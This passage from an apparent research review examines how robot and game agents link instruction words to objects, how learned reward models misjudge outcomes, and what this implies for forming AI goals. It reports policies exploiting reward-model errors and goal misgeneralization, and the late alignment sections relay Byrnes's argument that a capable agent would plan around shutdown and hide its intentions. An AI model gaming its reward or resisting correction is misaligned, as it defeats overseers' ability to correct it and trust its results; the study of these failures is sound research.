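*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested how well 13 models could judge whether an attempt had succeeded, using 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 0.77, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Models did well when the outcome depended on which object had visibly moved, but performed close to chance when it depended on physical contact, such as whether a part was fully inserted. When the evidence was unclear, they tended to call the attempt a success.

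By this account, wrong-object errors should be among the easier cases, but not every model scores well on them. The failures in one source are edited recordings in which the arm acts on the wrong object or leaves an object in the wrong place. On this source, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.79 and RoboReward-8B scored 0.52. RoboReward-8B had ranked first of 22 models on its developers' benchmark, so a model's rank depends heavily on which failures the test includes.

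Rewording an instruction can also change the score a reward model gives. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) showed models the same video with several paraphrases of its instruction and counted how often a video received both a failing score (1 or 2) and a successful one (4 or 5). For GPT-5.1, this happened with 15% of videos when the paraphrases only swapped in synonyms and 30% when they described the goal instead of the action. Some models gave contradictory scores to more than half of the videos, while the two RoboReward models did so for fewer than 12%.

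A reward model must give similar scores to paraphrases of an instruction, but this is not enough, because a model that ignored the instruction would do so too. The complementary test is to change a word that affects the instruction's meaning and check whether the score changes.

### Opening the wrong drawer

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, ran this test with a simulated robot that had to "open the middle drawer" while a drawer above it was already partly open. They scored 3,584 recorded attempts with Robometer under different instructions. The table gives the average probability of success:

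| Instruction given to Robometer | Robot opened the middle drawer | Robot opened the upper drawer instead |
|---|---|---|
| "Open the middle drawer" | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| "Open the top drawer" | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| "Pick up the cup" | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Robometer uses the instruction, since its scores drop sharply when the instruction is to pick up a cup. But when the instruction names the top drawer, it still gives higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. RoboReward-8B makes the same mistake. Both models have learned to recognize opening a drawer without connecting "middle" or "top" to a particular drawer.

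This resembles the problem of random distractors. If the wrong instruction paired with a video usually comes from an unrelated task, a reward model can reject it by recognizing the kind of task, without identifying the object. Luo and colleagues recommend adding training examples in which the robot performs the same action on another object in the scene.

They also trained policies against these rewards. The table gives the percentage of attempts with each outcome, before and after training, where a wrong-drawer failure means that the robot opened the upper drawer further without completing the task:

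| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-drawer failure |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 17.2 | 14.1 |
| True task completion | 31.1 | 15.7 |
| Robometer | 27.4 | 25.0 |
| RoboReward-8B | 23.1 | 25.7 |

On a real robot, policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 8.3% before training and 10.0% after training on the true reward. A researcher who looked only at the success rate would miss this and think the training had worked.

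### Why both outcomes increase

Checking Robometer's accuracy beforehand wouldn't have revealed the problem either. On the untrained policy's attempts, a randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But in about five in six of those failures, the policy opened neither drawer far enough, and Robometer gave these attempts low scores. When the policy failed by opening the wrong drawer, a success scored higher only 54% of the time.

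Luo and colleagues explain the training result with a standard formula. If training maximizes reward with a penalty for moving away from the original policy, the best new policy changes the probability of each attempt τ to

π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) e^(r(τ)/β)

where π₀ is the original policy, r is the reward and a smaller β means stronger optimization. When optimization is weak, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the overall average. Here the overall average was 0.32, with 0.64 for successes and 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures, which leaves about 0.18 for the other failures. If every attempt received the average score for its outcome and β were 0.5, successes would rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%, while other failures would fall from 69% to 47%. The reward model doesn't have to prefer the wrong drawer for training to make this failure more common.

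In a second task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube, with a slightly different red cube nearby as a decoy. Robometer scored stacks higher when the robot used the cube in one of the two positions, whichever cube it was. When the decoy was in that position, training raised the rate of wrong stacks from 20% to 69%. With the cubes swapped, training eliminated wrong stacks. The instruction and reward model were the same in both cases, so the second result doesn't show that Robometer could tell the cubes apart.

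Stronger optimization can also reduce success. In a restricted version of the drawer task, training could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of noise that steer the robot. In two runs, wrong-drawer failures rose by 46 and 39 out of 64 attempts, while successes fell by 8 and 6. Gumbsch and colleagues observed a more extreme case in a simulated assembly task, where the policy collected increasing reward from a vision-language model's yes-or-no answers but never completed the task. The model often output yes as soon as the robot picked up the part.

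AGILE has some protection against this because its reward model keeps receiving the agent's latest attempts as negative examples. The reward models in Luo's experiments stay fixed while the policy trains, so they can't correct the errors that the policy exploits. Lee and colleagues found that more accurate reward models generally led to more successful policies (a correlation of 0.83 in simulation). This is compatible with Luo's results, because a policy can succeed more often while also opening the wrong drawer more often.

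Luo and colleagues propose checking the reward model before training. A researcher labels a few hundred attempts by the original policy and compares the average reward for wrong-object failures with the average for the attempts those failures could replace. The comparison correctly predicted whether wrong-object failures would increase in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of the predictions in advance.

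They also found a fix for simulated training. After each attempt, the simulator moves every object not named in the instruction back to its original position, and Robometer scores the altered images. Opening the upper drawer then earns almost no extra reward, because the drawer looks unmoved. Success rose to 31.3%, while wrong-drawer failures rose to only 16.0%, about the same as with the true reward. But the simulator can do this only if someone has specified which drawer "middle" refers to, so the fix brings back part of the hand-written interpretation that the reward model was supposed to replace.

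## Agents built on pretrained vision and language models

Most of the agents described so far learned what "red" looks like and how to act on instructions that mention it from the same training episodes. A pretrained model has already learned from internet text and images which things people call red, and action training then has to connect that knowledge to the agent's movements. If an agent built this way fails on a new instruction, action training may have damaged its knowledge of the words, or the knowledge may be intact but have too little influence on what the agent does.

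*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) reports that early deep-learning agents started from random weights and mostly failed outside the settings they had trained in. Researchers then began to use pretrained parts, such as vision networks trained to classify objects and encoders that turn words or sentences into numbers. Lin's results with CLIP and BERT showed that not every encoder helps. More recent agents start from a complete vision-and-language model. A robot policy built this way and trained to output actions is called a vision-language-action model.

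### SIMA 2 in unfamiliar games

SIMA 2 is a Google DeepMind agent that plays 3D video games. It receives screen images and an instruction, and outputs text that a program converts into key presses and mouse movements. Its predecessor, SIMA 1, had a pretrained vision network but learned language from scratch, so it understood only the vocabulary of its training data.

The team first trained Gemini Flash-Lite, a small version of Google's Gemini model, to imitate recorded human play. In some recordings, one person gave instructions while another carried them out, so the instructions caused the actions. In others, a single player described their actions afterwards. The team mixed in ordinary Gemini training data to preserve the model's general abilities.

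The agent then trained with reinforcement learning on tasks that each consisted of a saved game state, an instruction and a function that checked whether the agent had succeeded. It earned a reward for completing the task or correctly answering a question about the scene, and some tasks had extra rewards meant to improve instruction following.

Without gameplay training, the Gemini models' knowledge of language was rarely enough to complete tasks. Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded on 3.2% of the automatically scored tasks and the larger Gemini Pro on 7.0%. SIMA 2 roughly doubled SIMA 1's success rate in the training games and came close to the rate of experienced players.

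SIMA 2 also played two games that were absent from its gameplay training, Minecraft and the Viking survival game ASKA, and beat SIMA 1 by over 10% in each. It completed 26 of 50 kinds of Minecraft task, while SIMA 1 completed only two, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider. On smaller samples of tasks, people new to these games succeeded on their first attempt about 19% of the time in Minecraft and 32% in ASKA, so the tests were hard.

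The agent's action training did not include these games, but Gemini's pretraining data probably included a lot of text about Minecraft. ASKA is a stricter test because it came out only in 2024. In ASKA, SIMA 2 could find a campfire that looked different from those in its training games, which SIMA 1 struggled to do.

Other examples suggest more directly that pretrained word meanings influenced the agent's actions. When told to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", SIMA 2 reasoned that this meant the red house and went there. It also followed instructions in French, German and Mandarin, although its gameplay data were in English. The team presents these as demonstrations and doesn't report success rates.

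It is unclear how much the reinforcement learning contributed, because the team doesn't compare game scores before and after that stage. In a separate experiment, the agent practised in ASKA on its own attempts, with one Gemini model proposing tasks and another scoring the results from 0 to 100. The agent initially passed the success threshold of 50 on less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, and eventually on all of them. The same reward model supplied the training signal and measured the improvement, so some of the gain could come from exploiting its errors. But the agent also got further in the game when people gave it instructions, and it built a shelter within an hour.

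### Succeeding without the instruction

Robot models of this kind mostly learn by imitating recorded demonstrations, usually without reward. A common benchmark is LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a bowl on a stove. Its test tasks differ from its training tasks only slightly, in where the objects start.

In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot model without instructions. On 24 tasks from RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark, it succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the same model trained with instructions. The scene alone usually showed what to do. For example, a can next to an open drawer meant the can belonged in the drawer.

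They explain this with an inequality from information theory:

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The left side is how much information the instruction ℓ and the action a share once the scene v is known. The right side is how uncertain the instruction is, given the scene. If every scene in the demonstrations has only one task, H is zero, so the words add no information beyond the scene. If ten tasks are equally common in the same scene, H is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and the model needs the words to tell the tasks apart.

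LIBERO contains both situations. In its Goal set, ten tasks share one scene, while in the other three sets the task can usually be inferred from the scene. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on three models trained with instructions, removing them only at test time. The table gives success rates in percent from both studies.

| Model | Spatial | Object | Long | Goal |
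|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lian's model, with instructions | 97.8 | 98.8 | 92.0 | 97.4 |
| Lian's model, trained without them | 90.2 | 99.6 | 86.0 | 9.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, instruction removed | 83.2 | 98.2 | 85.0 | 10.0 |
| π0.5, instruction removed | 68.2 | 56.6 | 71.6 | 10.2 |
| π0, instruction removed | 28.0 | 26.8 | 15.6 | 3.4 |

Without words, most of the models score about 10% on Goal, the rate expected from picking one of the ten tasks at random. On the other sets, Lian's result shows that a model can do well without language, but not that an ordinary model ignores it. Fang's result shows that models differ in how much they use language. OpenVLA-OFT barely needed the words outside Goal, while π0 depended on them heavily, though part of π0's drop may have come from the unfamiliarity of an empty instruction.

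It is therefore hard to tell from a success rate of 97% how much language contributed. This would be easier to judge if evaluations also reported the success rate without instructions and tested each scene with several different instructions.

### Nonsense instructions and a flaw in the test code

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced the instruction "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with "xxx" or a string of random letters, and the model made almost the same movements as before. It also reached for the salad dressing bottle's usual place when the bottle was gone. These are illustrated examples, not measured rates.

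Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, LIBERO-PRO, changes LIBERO's tasks in several ways, including rewording the instruction, moving objects and asking for a different target. They report that models that scored above 90% on LIBERO nearly collapsed when the benchmark moved the objects or changed the task.

However, *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) explains that the benchmark's released code mistakenly took the instruction from a file name that never changed. In the tests with reworded instructions or new tasks, the code kept giving the model the original instruction but scored it on the new one. Even a model that understood every word would have failed the new tasks. The nonsense examples would also be uninformative if the same code had delivered them, so Fang's test without instructions is better evidence.

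Chen and colleagues corrected the error and repeated the tests on π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, and GR00T-N1.7, from Nvidia. These are the average success rates over the four sets of tasks, in percent:

| Change | π0.5 | GR00T-N1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 93.1 |
| Instruction reworded | 95.6 | 92.2 |
| Objects look different | 87.0 | 77.4 |
| Objects swap places | 27.1 | 0.9 |
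| New target or goal | 25.6 | 20.2 |

The models handle changes that leave the correct movement the same but do badly when a different movement is needed. A high score on reworded instructions is weak evidence of understanding, because a model that repeats the familiar movement will pass. The new tasks were feasible, since a simple program given the objects' true positions completed 90 of 100 attempts in the set where π0.5 scored 11%.

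### New combinations of familiar parts

*Correcting Where, Preserving How* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the "red hat" test by changing one part of a LIBERO task at a time, such as asking the robot to move a familiar object to a destination where that object had never gone in training. π0.5 succeeded on 94.0% of the original tasks but only 39.0% of the changed ones. Its success rate was 40.5% with a new destination, 25.0% with a different target object and 41.0% with the task moved to another scene. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 97.6% to 14.0%, and GR00T-N1.7's from 94.6% to 13.0%.

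Hill's much smaller agent, which had no pretraining, did far better on new colour-shape pairs. The tasks are only loosely comparable, because a robot arm has to grasp and place objects, while Hill's agent only had to bump into them. But the difference in training data probably matters too. Hill's agent was given different instructions in similar rooms, and the same instruction in rooms with different layouts. LIBERO usually pairs one scene with one instruction and one kind of movement, so a model can learn the pairing without learning how the parts combine.

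### When the scene overrides the words

Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF, a benchmark that pairs familiar scenes with new instructions. They recorded how often the gripper touched the requested object and how often it touched the object from the scene's original training task. The gripper could touch both in one attempt, so the two figures can add up to more than 100%.

| Model | Touched the requested object | Touched the training object | Completed the requested task | Completed the training task |
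|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 83.6% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 63.0% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 65.6% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

OpenVLA-OFT completed the old task in more than three quarters of the attempts without being asked to. The robot was therefore physically able to act but pursued the wrong task. This resembles goal misgeneralization in agents that receive no instructions.

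Removing the training object from some of the scenes, while keeping the instructions the same, raised the average rate of touching the requested object from 39.0% to 64.4% and task success from 20.0% to 40.0%. The models had some ability to find the requested object, but the familiar training object distracted them.

### When the words trigger a memorized movement

A model can also respond strongly to the words of an instruction without connecting them to the objects they refer to. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a test with two objects, one above the other, so guessing would score 50%. The instruction named the target either by position ("top" or "bottom") or by colour ("red" or "blue"). In training, "red" had been paired with a downward movement, but in the test the red object was at the top.

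| Model | Position, first word | "Bottom" | "Red" | "Blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 65% | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Being-H0.5 | 100% | 30% | 95% | 45% |

A model that ignored colour words would be right about half the time, so GR00T-N1.6's score of 5% shows that it used them. The researchers conclude that "red" triggered the downward movement directly. The perfect scores on position words don't show that it understood those words any better. Moving up on "top" and down on "bottom" was still correct in the new layout, so a model that had learned only to link those words to those movements would also score 100%.

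Being-H0.5 mostly followed the layout, tending to take the upper object whatever the instruction said. This explains why it did well on "red" and badly on "bottom". Another model tested on the same benchmark followed the words of its instructions too mechanically.

Chen and colleagues found memorized movements in π0.5 by examining what it did as well as whether it succeeded. They changed the instruction or scene in 381 attempts and compared the robot's movements in each with the training tasks. The robot repeated the original task in 52% of attempts, carried out another training task in 15% and mixed tasks in 1%. It did what was asked, or nearly so, in 27%, and made no coherent movement in 4%.

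In one group of tests that changed several parts of the instruction, 21 of 30 attempts ended with the model doing a training task other than the original one. Repeating the original task could have meant that the model ignored the new words. Switching tasks shows that the words affected its behavior, but they led it to a familiar routine that didn't fit the request.

The model used vision to adjust its movements instead of replaying them blindly. When the researchers moved the target by 10 centimetres, the arm usually followed it. When they swapped the target with another object and then moved the other object by 10 centimetres, the arm followed that wrong object in all nine attempts, so vision was still guiding the details of the movement after the model had selected the wrong place.

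They also intervened inside the network, replacing the information that the action part of π0.5 reads during an attempt with information from another training task. The arm then ended nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 attempts, compared with none of 200 without the replacement. The replaced information came from both the image and the words, so this test alone doesn't show which mattered. In recordings from a real robot, exchanging only the instruction part redirected the predicted movement in about three quarters of cases, and exchanging only the image part did so in about a fifth.

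### Telling the two failures apart

If a robot goes to the place where an object used to be, it may be following a habit tied to the scene or a location tied to the word, and moving the object doesn't distinguish the two. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) therefore adds a test that keeps the scene unchanged but requests a different object in it. For example, the robot might be asked for butter in a scene from a training task about soup, where the butter is not in the place it occupied in its own training task.

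| What guides the arm | Soup moved, request for soup | Scene unchanged, request for butter |
|---|---|---|
| The scene | Soup's old place | Soup's place |
| A memorized location for the word | Soup's old place | Butter's old place |
| The object in the image | Soup | Butter |

Of the six models tested, OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA followed the scene, while π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5 went to the requested object's old location.

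This seems to conflict with Fang's finding that π0.5 often carries out the scene's original task. But many of Fang's instructions named background objects that had never been a target, or objects absent from the robot's training. The model can't recall a training location for such an object, so it may instead repeat the task it learned for that scene. π0.5 probably has both weaknesses, and the test determines which one appears.

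π0.5 also showed signs of knowing where the moved object was. After the researchers moved an object, π0.5's attention from the object's name to patches of the image followed the object to its new position. In π0, which came from the same vision-and-language model, it did not. The difference was already there before LIBERO training, so earlier robot training had evidently preserved the ability in one model and weakened it in the other.

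High attention doesn't prove that the network uses the information, so the researchers blocked two routes from the words to the action. One goes through the image, where the name can pick out matching patches, and the other is direct. Without any blocking, π0.5 reached the moved object in 29 of 200 attempts. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. The same instruction was therefore directing the arm towards the object through the image and towards the object's old place through the direct route.

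In the original scenes, π0.5 reached the target in 199 of 200 attempts with the direct route blocked. Both routes normally lead to the same place, so training on the demonstrations did not favour the one that uses the image. This is the same as the "dax" ambiguity, but with a location instead of a colour or shape.

### Repairs and their limits

Training data has to show the same scene with different instructions to stop a model from acting on the scene alone, and the same instruction with different layouts to stop it from recalling a location. LIBERO's Goal set varies the instruction but not the layout. Models can't solve it without the instructions, but π0.5 still succeeded only 34.2% of the time there when objects swapped places.

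Chen and colleagues added the second kind by mirroring or shifting training scenes and transforming the robot's path to match. In a controlled comparison, this raised π0.5's average success with swapped objects from 36% to 56%. Training on each original and its altered version in the same update raised it to 59%. Using four times as many original demonstrations produced no such improvement.

A real-robot experiment compared 400 demonstrations in one layout with 400 spread over four layouts. Success at new positions rose from 3 of 40 attempts with one layout to 30 with four, or 35 with paired updates. The variation also has to be visible. An early version mirrored scenes from front to back, which changed the correct movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. Success on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24%.

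With this repair, the model learned only the distinctions that the new data contained. On the Spatial tasks, it learned to respond to new destinations but still picked up a bowl when the instruction named another object, because every training instruction in that set involved a bowl.

Lian and colleagues changed the training objective instead. Their method, LangForce, favours actions that are more probable with the instruction than without it:

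log [π(a | v, ℓ) / p(a | v)]

If an action has a probability of 0.8 both with and without the instruction, the log ratio is zero, so the model gains nothing from an action it could predict from the scene alone. If the probability without the instruction is 0.2, the log ratio is log 4. On four simulated tasks, success rose from 55.2% to 66.5%, though about two points came from a change to the architecture. The improvement on RoboCasa, from 47.8% to 52.6%, is harder to attribute to language, since a model without instructions scored 44.6% there. In a real-robot test where the model had to choose the right one of four vegetables, success rose from 59.2% to 80.8%.

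Other methods leave the trained model alone and correct its actions as it runs. Fang's method, Counterfactual Action Guidance (CAG), computes one action with the instruction and one without it, then exaggerates the difference:

a = a₀ + ω(a₁ − a₀)

Here a₀ is the action without the instruction, a₁ is the action with it, and ω is 1.5 for π0.5. Suppose negative values move the arm towards the familiar object and positive values move it towards the requested one. If a₀ is −1 and a₁ is −0.2, the result is −1 + 1.5 × 0.8 = 0.2, and the arm changes direction. On LIBERO-CF, this raised π0.5's success from 13.2% to 16.8%, or to 21.7% when a separately trained vision-only model supplied a₀.

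CAG assumes that the instruction moves the arm toward the correct target. When the instruction instead sends the arm to an object's old location, amplifying its effect can make performance worse. In tests by Zhang, Li and colleagues, CAG reduced the number of times π0.5 reached a moved can of soup from 21 to 5 out of 50.

Their own method, Pathway-Separated Guidance (PSG), treats the two routes separately:

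ṽ = v + 5(v − v₁) − (v − v₂)

The model's ordinary movement is v. Blocking the route through the image gives v₁, and blocking the direct route gives v₂. Positive numbers here mean movement towards the moved object, and negative numbers mean movement towards its old place. If v = −1, v₁ = −1.2 and v₂ = −0.4, PSG gives −1 + 5 × 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.6, so the arm heads for the object. If the action without an instruction were −0.5, CAG would give −1.25 and send the arm towards the old place even faster.

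With PSG, π0.5's success rate on LIBERO-PRO's Object set with moved targets rose from 16.6% to 40.8%, while its average on the original tasks fell only from 96.7% to 95.2%. The two multipliers were chosen using some of the starting positions also used in the evaluation, which may slightly inflate the result. PSG can't help where the model has no usable link between an object's name and the object. It brought no improvement for barbecue sauce, whose name drew hardly more attention to the right bottle than to other objects.

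ReGuide, the method from *Correcting Where, Preserving How*, uses a separate module to identify and locate the requested object. It moves the arm close to the object in a position familiar from training, then lets the original model take over. Success rates on changed tasks rose by up to 56.8 percentage points in simulation and 75 points on a real robot. The models evidently kept much of their skill at handling objects, but the separate module connected the words to the scene.

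### Reinforcement learning after imitation

Reinforcement learning might seem a natural remedy, because it rewards the robot for succeeding instead of for copying a demonstration. Chen and colleagues tested this by giving an imitation-trained π0.5 a further stage of reinforcement learning on LIBERO. The model tried the training tasks in simulation and received a reward for completing them. Its success during training rose from about 80% to 88%, but its ability to follow changed instructions hardly moved. These are success rates in percent before and after the reinforcement learning:

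| Set | Swapped objects, before | Swapped objects, after | New target or goal, before | New target or goal, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 55.4 | 55.4 | 21.2 | 20.2 |
| Object | 23.8 | 22.4 | 16.6 | 16.8 |
| Goal | 40.2 | 40.4 | 19.4 | 16.4 |
| Long | 15.2 | 16.0 | 15.0 | 18.8 |

This is probably because the reward came only from the original instructions and scenes, where a robot that goes to the usual place earns as much as one that looks for the named object. The updates therefore strengthen both behaviors. What the model had learned by imitation mattered more than the added reward. The model trained on mirrored and shifted scenes kept most of its advantage after the same stage, averaging 53% with swapped objects compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

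Each model had only one fairly short training run, so longer training might change the result. However, Luo's drawer experiment supports the same conclusion, since even training on the true reward didn't make wrong-drawer failures less common.

Neither result rules out using reward to teach a pretrained model to follow its instructions. A robot model's equivalent of the red ball task would swap objects and change requests during the reinforcement learning itself, so that going to a memorized place often earns no reward.

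## From following words to having a goal about a concept

Success on unseen word combinations is a fact about an agent's behaviour, but the alignment question is about what the agent is trying to achieve. An argument from one to the other takes four steps:

1. Reward training can produce agents that act correctly on combinations of words they never met in training.
2. Their behaviour therefore depends on the separate properties that the words name, not on memorized pairs.
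3. Reward can therefore attach an agent's goal to a chosen concept.
4. Reward might therefore do the same for concepts that matter in alignment, such as honesty or human welfare.

Alignment writers don't seem to cite the instruction-following experiments when they debate how goals form, so this argument is a reconstruction rather than a published position. But several have taken positions on its last two steps for other reasons.

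### Whether the behaviour depends on separate properties

The experiments support the first step only under favourable conditions. Agents did well on new colour-shape pairs and on lifting new objects, but they scored 0.40 on new negations after practising only six. Hill and colleagues say their agent "in no way exhibits complete systematicity".

The second step is well supported for colours and shapes, because with competing distractors, an agent could succeed reliably only by responding to something that varied with colour and something that varied with shape.

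However, the agent could be responding to the color of the hat's surface or only to the color of the pixels that show it. In a simulated room with steady lighting, the two nearly always match. They would differ under a red lamp, which makes a white hat look red. The red hat test doesn't include such a case, so it can't show whether the agent seeks red objects or red patches in the image.

These results don't refute Yudkowsky's claim that existing methods can at best aim a system at shallow functions of its sense data, because an agent that steers towards a hat-shaped patch of red pixels would get a perfect score on the test. They are evidence that reward can make behaviour depend on two properties separately, but not that those are properties of the world rather than of the image.

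### Several goals behind the same behaviour

Even if the agent responds to red hats themselves, its behaviour fits more than one goal. The standard illustration is CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. Di Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end, then moved it to random places. In the cases they count as goal misgeneralization, the agent missed the coin and ran on to the end of the level. This became less likely as they placed the coin randomly in more of the training levels.

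Alex Turner makes the same point in general terms in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Training that selects for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. For example, if the goal is the only red object around, training also selects for reaching red objects. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger found that their agents generally pursued a mixture of possible goals rather than a single one, often for no reason that the researchers could identify.

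An agent could also pass the test if its only goal were reward and it treated red hats as a means to it. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. Turner argues that training is unlikely to produce such an agent, because updates strengthen the computations that led to the reward, and these are mostly about trash when the agent is putting trash in a bin.

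DeepMind (2022) describes an experiment that is consistent with this. An agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. The researchers then replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed the new partner, even though it could observe that its reward was negative, so it was pursuing neither reward nor the correct order. This supports Turner's point about reward, but it also shows that training had given the agent the wrong goal.

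The best reply to this objection is that two different goals must lead to different behaviour in some situation, and researchers can build that situation. The red hat test already provides one for an agent that memorizes phrases or ignores one of the words. Behaviour can never rule out every alternative, because the alternatives are endless, but researchers can also look inside the network. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) defines an internally represented goal broadly enough to include both an explicit learned reward model and any learned representation that plays the same role. The signal that Ji and colleagues isolated in robots might qualify, because it marks the object named in the instruction and strengthening it changed which object the robot took.

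Finding the correct goal matters more as agents become more capable. Ngo and colleagues consider an agent that plans with two learned models, one of how the world responds to its actions and one of reward. If the reward model is wrong, improving the world model makes the agent pursue the wrong goal more competently.

### The reward was always correct

In the red hat experiments, the reward was always correct and the distractors ruled out the most likely wrong readings. Step 3 therefore needs two conditions. Reward can attach behaviour to a concept if the reward matches the concept in every episode and enough episodes distinguish the concept from its likely substitutes.

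That is still a substantial result because, as Shah and colleagues emphasize, a correct specification doesn't guarantee the intended goal. The designer also only has to judge correctly in the episodes where red and its substitutes don't coincide, without explaining to the network what red is.

For real-world goals, those judgements are the hard part. David Silver and Richard Sutton propose that a neural network could compute the reward for whatever goal a user states. For the goal "improve my fitness", it might combine the user's heart rate, hours of sleep and number of steps. This resembles AGILE, except that the network's inputs are measurements of a person's life instead of images of a grid.

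Steven Byrnes, who researches the alignment of reinforcement learning agents, argues in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that the plan will fail. For example, if the reward counts steps on a wearable tracker, the agent could earn a high reward by taking the tracker from the user and attaching it to a paint shaker. The reward doesn't distinguish shaking from walking, just as Robometer gave similar scores for opening two different drawers.

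Silver and Sutton would let users correct the reward with feedback. Byrnes agrees that developers can keep fixing such errors for some time by turning the agent off, changing the reward or environment, and retraining it. But an agent that plans well enough would treat being turned off as an obstacle to plan around, and might hide its intentions until the developers could no longer stop it, whereas a wrong choice in a simulated room affects only one episode.

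Byrnes describes a further dilemma in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025). Extensive reward training brings an AI's desires closer to what the reward function measures, including its mistakes. With less training, the desires depend more on the order in which the AI learned things and on how it extends its concepts to new situations. The red hat agents largely avoided this dilemma. Training them for longer carried little risk of this kind because their reward had no known mistakes to exploit, an advantage that a reward for human welfare would not have.

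### Obedience without a lasting goal

An agent that goes to a red hat when told to may have no lasting goal about red hats, since the next instruction may name a blue ball. If it has any lasting goal, it is probably something like going to whatever the instruction names.

Agents without instructions are a better model of lasting goals because their preferences have to be in their weights. Brown and Young found that these preferences outlasted a second stage of training but were broader than the training goals. Agents whose training goals had more distinct features pursued a wider range of objects. Most of the evidence for accurate targeting therefore comes from agents whose goals are temporary.

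An agent with a lasting goal can also resist rewards that would change that goal. Byrnes gives the example of a person who avoids an addictive drug. In his account, the brain's reward system would treat the drug as good, but the person avoids it because they have learned to see addiction as bad. Some people even take medicine to make a drug less rewarding. An agent that valued red hats in this way might avoid training that would make it value something else. The instruction-following experiments can't reveal this because their agents have no way to influence their own training.

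The best reply is that designers may want obedience. Seth Herd, in *Goals selected from learned knowledge*, suggests the goal "Do what I mean, and check with me", which would let designers keep control without having to specify everything people value. If the goal is meant to be about the concept "what the instruction means", then success on new instructions is direct evidence about that goal, and "red hat" is one of many test cases for it.

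In a simulated room, an agent's behavior can't show whether it follows what an instruction says or what a person means by it, because the same program determines both. A test would need cases where the two differ. For example, someone might ask for "the red hat" while pointing at an orange one, with a bright red hat out of their sight. An agent that follows the words would take the red hat and fail the test, even if it were perfectly systematic about words. One that follows the person's intention would take the orange hat or ask which one they meant.

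### Concepts that the agent already has

In most of these experiments, the agent learned what "red" meant from the same reward that taught it to go to red things. Herd instead proposes taking a concept that a system already has and making it the system's goal.

Herd compares reward training to explaining kindness to an alien without a shared language. Someone could show the alien many examples of people helping each other, but it might infer something related and wrong, such as charity in a condescending sense. If the person could read the alien's mind, they could instead wait until it thought of kindness and signal "that!". Similarly, Herd would let a system learn about the world first and then select its goal from the concepts it has learned. He groups three proposals under this heading:

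- Byrnes's plan to find a concept in a trained agent and set the weights of its critic so that the agent values that concept.
- John Wentworth's plan to redirect a search process that might arise inside a predictive network.
- Stating the goal in words to an agent built around a language model.

One argument for this approach is that prediction gives a network much more information than reward does. A prediction error carries detailed information about what happened, while a reward is a single number for how good the outcome was. Prediction should therefore produce richer concepts to choose from than reward alone would. Herd grants that designers could still select the wrong concept, and that a concept's role may change if any part of the network continues to learn.

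Herd therefore supports attaching a goal to a learned concept but doubts that rewarding examples does this reliably. He writes that even "do what this guy wants" seems hard to convey by rewarding examples. A commenter on his post suggests that the contrast may be too sharp, because reward training might also work by selecting from what a network has already learned.

Turner's account of reward gives a reason to expect this. He suggests that an update is easier to make along the lines of an existing concept. If someone already runs from wolves, for example, one frightening encounter with a bear may teach them to run from large furry animals in general. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* makes a similar argument about advanced AI. Natural selection couldn't aim human motivation directly at genetic fitness, because people had no such concept until recently, but an AI may have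 concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early in its training. The essay acknowledges that an AI can understand a concept without caring about it, and argues only that early understanding makes the concept more likely to shape the AI's motivation.

Turner's argument is about agents trained by methods like those in the instruction-following studies, where reward directly adjusts the policy. He says he has not yet tried to analyse how starting from a pretrained language model would affect the argument.

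Two of the instruction-following studies come close to testing whether a goal can attach to a concept the agent already has. Hill's agent could lift a helicopter that it had only practised finding, but it had already been rewarded for finding it. Yu's agent, which learned "watermelon" only from questions, provides better evidence because no command had ever made a watermelon the goal. However, its network's design already connected knowing a word to acting on it.

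In robots built on pretrained models, having the concept of an object didn't determine whether the robot was guided by the object or by its usual place when the training examples didn't distinguish the two. This is evidence against assuming that knowing a concept is enough to have a goal about it.

### From visible properties to human values

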